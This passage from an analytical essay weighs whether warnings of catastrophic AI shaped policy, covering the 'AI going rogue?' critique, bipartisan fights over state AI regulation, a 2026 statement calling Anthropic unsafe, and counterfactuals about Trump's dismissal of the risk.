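Some critics think that governments have given too much attention to warnings of catastrophe. When von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, someone on the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian research centre, called it a textbook case of regulatory capture. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the fullest version of this complaint in *AI going rogue?*. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies.

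Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and locking in political choices. Their examples include von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment to help lead work on a European code of practice, and SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. These examples show that people who warn of extinction had access to governments. They are weaker evidence that this access changed policy, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the speech and Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

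Bareis and colleagues also write that Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. This example counts against their argument, because Andreessen lists existential risk among the enemies of progress and Vance went to Paris to turn the discussion away from it. The British institute would have been a better example, since it kept its work on weapons and loss of control and dropped its work on bias.

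### Alliances across party lines

Members of Congress have not divided neatly by party over AI regulation, as they would if political loyalty decided who believed the warnings. FGS Global (2025) reported that when Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, the critics included three prominent Republicans, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, Republicans also dropped a similar moratorium from the annual defence bill, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

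Trump then issued his order against state laws, but state lawmakers of both parties kept regulating AI, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. In September 2025, Hawley had also introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Many of these lawmakers were defending states' rights or worrying about children and electricity bills, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they expect AI to escape control.

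A statement of 18 November 2026, organised by the Center for AI Safety, described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark signed it, as did Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom.

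People can sign such a statement for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic is too reckless, while an accelerationist may think its warnings are hypocritical. The statement is therefore good evidence that opinions of AI companies do not follow one political line, but it does little to show that the signatories agree about the risk.

### What would have happened without the dismissal?

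Even if Trump had never called the danger a hoax, but had faced the same companies, race with China and Congress, there would probably still have been no new federal law on AI risk in the autumn of 2026. The House had adjourned until after the midterms, and the Senate was due to leave within weeks.

In November, Trump accepted that AI needed guardrails but still rejected "robust regulation". If he had opposed regulation because he thought the danger was a hoax, this change should have made him more willing to regulate. That suggests his policy did not depend on the denial, although he may have softened his language without changing his mind.

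Political dismissal may have mattered more in 2025, when Lutnick changed the American institute. An administration that did not object to its predecessor's safety policy might have kept loss of control among the institute's stated priorities. But an administration that cared only about growth might have made the same change, and no draft or memo shows which explanation is right. For lobbying, the two drafts of the June order do provide that kind of evidence. There was little political dismissal in California and Britain, so decisions there would probably have been the same without it.

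The posts could still have an effect in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races, according to the news site Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well, so politicians may now be less afraid of the industry's campaign spending.

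Any law will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so Democrats would need Republican votes. The posts of September 2026 will have affected legislation if Republicans who might have supported a law reject it because they have come to see the warnings as a Democratic hoax.
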